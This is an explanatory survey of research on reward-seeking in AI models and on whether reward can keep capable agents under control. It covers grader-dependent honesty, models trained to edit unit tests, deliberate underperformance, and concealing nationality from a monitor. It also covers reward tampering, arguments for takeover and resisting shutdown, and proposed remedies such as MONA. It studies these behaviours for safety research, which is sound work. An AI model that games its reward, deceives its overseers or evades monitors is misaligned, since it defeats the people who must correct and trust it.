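Averaged over these tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or the invented law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't involved, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to every authority they read about. The increase was clear on the short programming tasks and one of the longer sets, but results were mixed on two others.

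The researchers also tested whether honesty depended on beliefs about the grader. In one task, a model needs administrator rights to finish its work, and its supervisor grants them only if the model promises never to use an editing tool that the task requires. The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and then broke it, in about 300 runs per condition.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
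|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finished tasks didn't make it dishonest. The large change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty, even though the documents said that leadership wanted the opposite. A second test, in which a model has to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

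These results suggest that honest behaviour in an evaluation can depend on whether the model thinks honesty earns reward. They don't show how the released o3 would behave, because the checkpoints had no safety training.

### Models trained to cheat

If the method measures reward-seeking, training a model to exploit its grader should probably increase the gap. Redwood Research had independently trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, with rewards for passing unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each trained model with its original version, using the same documents and settings. The table shows the gaps for list comprehensions on short programming tasks.

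| Model | Mean gap over the three opposing parties | Gap against users |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 33 points | 29 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat | 86 points | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5, original | 2 points | 0 points |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to cheat | 15 points | 7 points |

The other two style choices followed the same trend, and the models trained to cheat generally had larger gaps on the other tasks too. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the task with the broken promise. Redwood Research had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with the sizes of the changes.

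The documents never mentioned editing test files. If a model had learned only to edit those files, there would be no reason to expect it to adopt the grader's preferences about lists. The increase is therefore evidence that training a model to cheat can teach it something broader, at least in gpt-oss-120b, where the effect was large.

### What the measurements leave open

The method can't distinguish a model that seeks reward as an end in itself (a *terminal* motive) from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification (an *instrumental* motive), because both do what they think the grader rewards. A follow-up post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, says that current reward-seeking is probably terminal, but that all the researchers' results fit both explanations. It proposes changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its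 long-term goals, since an instrumental reward-seeker should lose interest in graders without that power.

The fine-tuned copies may also differ from the originals in more than their beliefs, because fine-tuning can weaken earlier training. The researchers did not compare the copies with the originals on a wide range of unrelated prompts. In another experiment, they tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too well on a test. In some of its reasoning, it believed this had already happened, and it deliberately did badly because it thought it was no longer clever enough to do well.

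Almost every reported rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. In one check on a smaller model, five repeated runs ended within 4 points of each other, though any two shared over 80% of their documents. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a change from 33 to 86 points, but it could more easily explain small differences. The rise during training also comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. The researchers considered whether later checkpoints simply absorb the documents better or recall them more often while reasoning, and concluded that neither explanation adequately accounted for the rise.

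One reader who commented on the researchers' forum post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, admitted to having mostly skimmed the paper. The reader pointed out that it does not examine the model's internal workings and that its example transcripts are cherry-picked, though the measured gaps don't depend on those examples. The reader also suspected that a strict company policy on quotation marks was too odd for the model to take seriously, which would favour the grader. This could inflate a gap, but it would explain the growth during training only if later checkpoints discounted the policy for its oddness more than earlier ones did. The objection also doesn't apply to the honesty test, because leadership could plausibly want honesty.

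Another reader asked whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust such documents. One of the researchers replied that the method might fail on more capable models, which would notice false information more easily.

Anthropic has looked for awareness of graders inside its own models. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which supports the idea that beliefs about graders can affect what a model does. But Anthropic's report, as quoted in the discussion of the forum post, describes the effects as mostly superficial changes to style and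 presentation.

### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

Learning to cheat on some tasks can also change how a model behaves on others. Anthropic researchers studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Højmark and colleagues, summarising this and a related study, report that training on overt reward hacking increased misbehaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. They suggest that the models had learned to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

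Reward-seeking best explains misbehaviour that a model might expect a grader to reward. If a model also misbehaves where no grader would approve, it may instead have learned a general disregard for what its developers want. The two can develop together, because whenever a model recognises that an exploit is unwanted but earns reward for using it, training reinforces choosing reward over the developers' intentions.

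Developers use *inoculation prompting* to try to remove this conflict. During training, they tell the model that they want it to do whatever earns the most reward, even if that looks like cheating. A model that exploits a faulty test is then following instructions, so the reward no longer strengthens disobedience. Højmark and colleagues report that this reduces the spread of misbehaviour but doesn't always prevent it.

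*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* predicts that inoculation prompting would slow the growth of reward-seeking but not stop it, since developers can't reward a model for not trying to get reward. Where a model had not noticed any conflict, the prompting might speed up that growth by drawing the model's attention to the reward. The researchers have not yet tested these predictions. They suggest measuring the gap repeatedly during training, because a sudden rise could reveal tasks where the model thinks it is earning reward for something its developers don't want.

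## Can reward keep a capable system under control?

Suppose a system does plan to maximise reward, understands the world well and looks far ahead. Designers control such a system only while its best way to earn reward is to do what they want. The system might instead take over the mechanism that computes or delivers the reward, which researchers call *reward tampering*. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, warn that reinforcement learning gives agents an incentive to gain power in order to do this.

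### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne developed this warning into an argument in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022). In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain it using an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera reads. That number has always matched the one on the box, so the agent can't tell from experience which of the two determines its reward.

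The agent can test whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. From then on, the agent's best plan is to make the camera see a 1 forever and to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. More energy always makes the camera slightly safer. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with people for all usable energy, win, and leave them none to live on.

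Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, restates the six premises and defends each one.

| Premise | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | An agent that never considers where its reward comes from |
| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | An agent that training keeps close to human behaviour |
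| 3. It does not dismiss in advance the idea that reward depends on the physical signal | An agent that has only ever seen a chessboard |
| 4. Testing that idea costs little | An agent with a short horizon |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | An agent in a sealed room |
| 6. An advanced agent beats a weaker one in any contest it can win | An agent no more capable than people |

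Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimisers, which challenges the first premise. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent must test ideas about what produces reward, and he expects it to use the same strategy elsewhere. The example shows that a capable agent must be able to investigate its reward, but not that it will do so whenever it can. This objection doesn't apply to an agent that already plans to maximise reward.

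Cohen accepts that the second premise may not hold for a quantiliser, or for a policy that is penalised for departing from imitation of people. But a model that imitates people cannot predict with confidence what they would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to many different responses. An optimiser can then pick whichever of these best serves its goal. Cohen also expects developers to find such penalties less useful once reinforcement learning outperforms people.

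Whether the third premise holds depends on the agent's experience. For an agent that knows only chess, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one about computers and memory cells. An agent that works in the real world already has to model such things, so the second hypothesis adds less complexity.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how many steps the agent has left. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 1% chance. The agent can lose at most 1 point, the maximum reward for a step, in a one-step experiment. If the hypothesis is right, it can earn 1 instead of 0.6 at every later step. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4 points, so the experiment is worthwhile. With 100 steps left, the expected gain is only 0.4 points.

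Cohen concedes that the argument also depends on the agent being able to run the experiment. An agent that no longer receives rewards, and knows it, can't test either hypothesis. It would maximise the average of the rewards under the two hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. With enough resources, it would both guard a piece of paper showing a 1 and improve the world to raise the number on the box.

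To avoid the fifth premise, Cohen designed a short-sighted agent that shares a sealed room with its human operator. The episode ends if anything threatens the seal, so power outside the room can't raise the agent's reward. He doubts that many developers would go to this trouble unless the law required it.

The sixth premise has to be very strong. If an agent reliably earns 0.9 per step by doing its job, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, a takeover is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 90%. Cohen applies the premise only to systems far more capable than people.

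He estimates that if human-level AI arrives by 2070, the chance of an existential catastrophe is at least 39%. Of the remaining 61%, he assigns 48 percentage points to people stopping dangerous systems by law or force. He assigns only 10 to the possibility that every dangerously advanced agent run by careless developers violates at least one of the argument's premises. These are his personal judgements, and no experiment has tested the whole argument.

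### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

An agent can make its reward function give the wrong number by altering the function or by feeding it false information. A model does the first when it edits the tests for its own program, and a cleaning robot does the second when it tapes a picture of a tidy room over its camera. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses the two problems separately.

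Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an incentive to tamper if it can cause a change that would raise its reward. They look for such incentives in diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The agent gains nothing by altering its reward function if no chain of arrows leads from an action, through the function, to the reward it maximises. If there is such a chain, the agent may have an incentive to tamper, but the diagram alone doesn't prove it.

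In the main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. Visiting the user corrects the reward function, but the agent can also change the rewards itself by standing on certain squares.

An ordinary agent maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. Changing Θₜ can therefore increase the total. Another design evaluates the whole future with the function in force now, at time k:

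Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

A later change to the function no longer directly alters a plan's value, but it still affects how the agent will act afterwards. The result therefore depends on whether the agent takes this into account.

| Design | Behaviour in the example | Remaining incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Makes both objects rewarding and collects both | To alter the function |
| Uses the present function and foresees changes in its own behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks | To prevent corrections |
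| Uses the present function and ignores such changes when planning | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds | None to influence the function |
| Treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward | Visits the user, then collects diamonds | To obtain more evidence |
| Uses the function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | Predicts that choice and collects diamonds | To learn more about that choice |

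The third design accepts corrections because it plans as if it will always follow its current reward function, even though it will follow the new one after a correction. The proof assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, for example, the agent might change it to appear more cooperative.

None of these designs stops the agent from taping pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues propose calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent that has taped up a picture knows there is no diamond behind it, so it gets no reward for it. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has completed the task.

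Cohen considers this remedy unworkable in general because he thinks designers would have to supply a perfect model of the world. Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its model, but designers then need a way to interpret what it has learned. Their paper proves results about idealised agents and illustrates them in small grids, but it does not demonstrate a way to interpret a large neural network's model. The results also don't help if the reward function was wrong to begin with, since an agent can exploit a mistake in it without tampering with anything.

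### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Resources and freedom of action are useful for many goals, so an agent might seek power without wanting to tamper with its reward. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (Turner et al., 2021) formalises this idea.

Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off, which leaves it in the state "off" for ever, or stay on and settle in one of three other states. Only the long-run average reward matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. "Off" has the highest reward in 6 of these, so the optimal policy stays on in the other 18, or 75% of cases.

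The theorem extends this counting argument to larger environments with suitable symmetries. If one choice keeps open copies of all the outcomes available after another, plus some more, optimal policies favour the first choice for most rearrangements of any reward function. "Power" here means having more options, which need not involve control over people. The theorem does not give the probability that a real reward will have this effect, because designers don't assign rewards at random. A designer who wants the agent to accept being switched off can choose one of the six assignments that favour shutdown.

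A further objection is that training doesn't produce optimal policies, as Turner himself later argued in his essay on reward optimisers. Finding the best policy is infeasible in anything as complicated as the real world.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimality in 2022. Their result covers any *retargetable* decision procedure, meaning one that a change of parameters can redirect from one outcome to another. This includes some agents that settle for a good enough outcome or are only more likely to choose better outcomes. The theorem does not establish whether training a neural network is retargetable in this sense, which depends on how networks learn. This objection is weaker for a system that already plans competently to maximise reward, but the result still depends on which reward it maximises.

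### The off-switch game

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists conditions under which an AI system would resist being switched off. The system would have to know that it is a computer with an off-switch and that being switched off would make its goals less likely to be achieved. It would also have to choose its actions by their consequences in many areas.

One remedy is to leave the system uncertain about what it should maximise. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows, so the machine has to learn it from the person's behaviour. "The Off-Switch Game", by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, applies this idea to a single decision. The machine can act, switch itself off, or wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the machine off.

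Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person prevents every bad outcome. In general, if U is the unknown value of the action,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring to a perfect judge, and the right side is the value of the best choice the machine can make on its own. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is better if the judge's decision could change what the machine does.

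If the judge makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e

This equals 2 when e is 0.4, so deferring stops being worthwhile once the judge is wrong more than 40% of the time. That threshold falls as the machine becomes more confident.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Judge's error rate at which the two are equal |
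|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In each row, the machine should defer as long as the judge errs less often than the machine would by acting. This is reasonable if the machine's confidence is justified. But suppose it is 99% confident that its action is good when the true probability is 60%, and the judge errs 5% of the time. The machine calculates that deferring is worth 9.4 and acting 9.8, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5, so it should have deferred.

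Such overconfidence can come from a wrong model of people. Everitt and colleagues explain that the machine never observes the intended reward, so designers must specify how people's behaviour relates to it. If that specification is wrong, the machine may treat a real correction as uninformative. The usual models also assume that people are roughly rational, and they don't describe behaviour that the machine has manipulated.

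The machine's uncertainty can also run out, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. Once the machine has learned all it can from people, it gains nothing by waiting for their verdict, even if its conclusions are wrong. Russell replies that a machine that has learned people's preferences correctly no longer needs correcting, but this holds only if the true preferences were among those the machine considered possible. Cohen partly agrees with Russell, because a machine that can't resolve its uncertainty would try to satisfy all the remaining possibilities at once, as would the agent that can no longer see its reward.

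The machine's incentive to learn can also be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues warn that the machine might forcibly interrogate the user. Cohen adds that it could tamper with evidence about preferences just as it could with rewards, since both reach it through physical signals. He also points out that an off-switch may be of little use if the agent has already set up a helper to continue its plan. The game proves that uncertainty can make deference worthwhile in a single decision with a working switch, but not that a trained system will have the right kind of uncertainty.

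### Approving one step at a time

Another approach is to shorten the agent's horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine *myopic optimisation* with *non-myopic approval*. MONA ignores the rewards that follow later and considers only the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval:

r_MONA = r_immediate + r_approval

The overseer rewards actions that seem likely to help, without waiting to see how they turn out. The agent can therefore learn long plans only if the overseer can see how each step helps.

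In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the first step checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point in the first step, and the program then earns 1 point if the tests were easy but 0.6 if they were thorough. Ordinary training favours easy tests because their total is 2 rather than 1.6. MONA trains the first step only on the reward from that step, which is 1 either way, so the easier second step gives the model no reason to prefer easy tests.

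Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. Ordinary training led the model to write trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, the model earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training encoded nationality in the tone of the text, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions changed when only the nationality was changed. The model trained with MONA made roughly the best decisions possible without nationality, and changing the nationality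 did not affect them.

The monitor may not have caused the concealment. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, the model still hid it. They suggest that the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

In a third experiment, an agent in a grid with two boxes earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode was meant to end when a camera detected this. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that they could push both into the hole, but the myopic agent did not. Approval based on somewhat inaccurate predictions still worked, but when the predictions were very inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

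The source of the approval also matters. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen model that completed the loan task, the model in training learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of its text. Its decisions again depended on nationality, even though it was still optimising only one step.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A model can still write a program that returns the expected test outputs, or persuade the overseer to approve a bad action. Using MONA also means missing good strategies that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts before it proved brilliant. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose mistakes they considered limited in scale and usually detectable.

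Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later rewards under their model of training. Their experiments support this in small settings, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, for the two language tasks. An agent's task may now run to 100 turns, and it is still unclear whether overseers could give useful approval at every turn. Farquhar and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that single-step cheating will be easier to catch, but they have not established this.

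### Predicting without pursuing goals

In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" (2025), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors propose giving up reward-maximising agents for some purposes. One part of their *Scientist AI* would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. It would average the predictions of several theories, weighted by how probable each theory is.

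It could also check the actions of other AI systems. For example, it might block any action with more than a 1% chance of causing serious harm. If two equally probable theories put an action's chance at 0% and 20%, the average is 10%, so it would block the action. A system that relied only on the first theory it found might allow the action.

The safety argument is that a system that only predicts has no goal that power would help it achieve. But people could ask it which action would best achieve some goal, and then take that action. Bengio and co-authors recognise that a predictor can become part of an agent in this way, so its safety also depends on how people use it. Cohen also mentions the worry that a very capable predictor might make deliberate errors at critical moments.

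Using the system as a check also has a problem. Cohen argues that an agent trained to get its actions past a human or automated checker will look for weaknesses in the checker to exploit. A better checker makes this harder, but the incentive remains unless the agent itself is different. The 2025 paper presents a research plan with theoretical support. It does not show that a large trained system would stay free of goals or estimate harm accurately in unfamiliar situations.

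### Rewards that users adjust

David Silver and Richard Sutton keep reward maximisation but want to make the reward adjustable. Their essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) argues that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, using *grounded* rewards that measure events in the world. An agent that helps someone get fit, for example, might receive a reward based on their heart rate, sleep and step count.

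A neural network would combine these measurements into a single reward, and the user's feedback would adjust the network. If the agent increased the step count by making the user walk on an injured ankle, the user could complain and the network would give less weight to steps. Silver and Sutton suggest that this would let people correct a badly chosen reward gradually, before it did great harm.

Earlier successes of reinforcement learning show that agents can learn a great deal from measured outcomes, but the essay does not test whether user feedback would keep a highly capable agent under control. Steven Byrnes criticises this part of the plan in "'The Era of Experience' has an unsolved technical alignment problem" (2025), arguing that an agent that maximises approval has reason to deceive or manipulate the people who give it, and that a capable agent might also prevent them from changing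 its reward.

Everitt and colleagues' analysis makes the objection more specific. If users can update the reward, the reward function may change. An ordinary agent may try to control the updates, and an agent that protects its present reward may try to block them. An agent that plans with its present reward and ignores future changes would do neither, but Silver and Sutton do not specify such a design. Even that agent could exploit errors in the present reward, such as the missing penalty for walking on an injured ankle, until the user noticed and corrected them.
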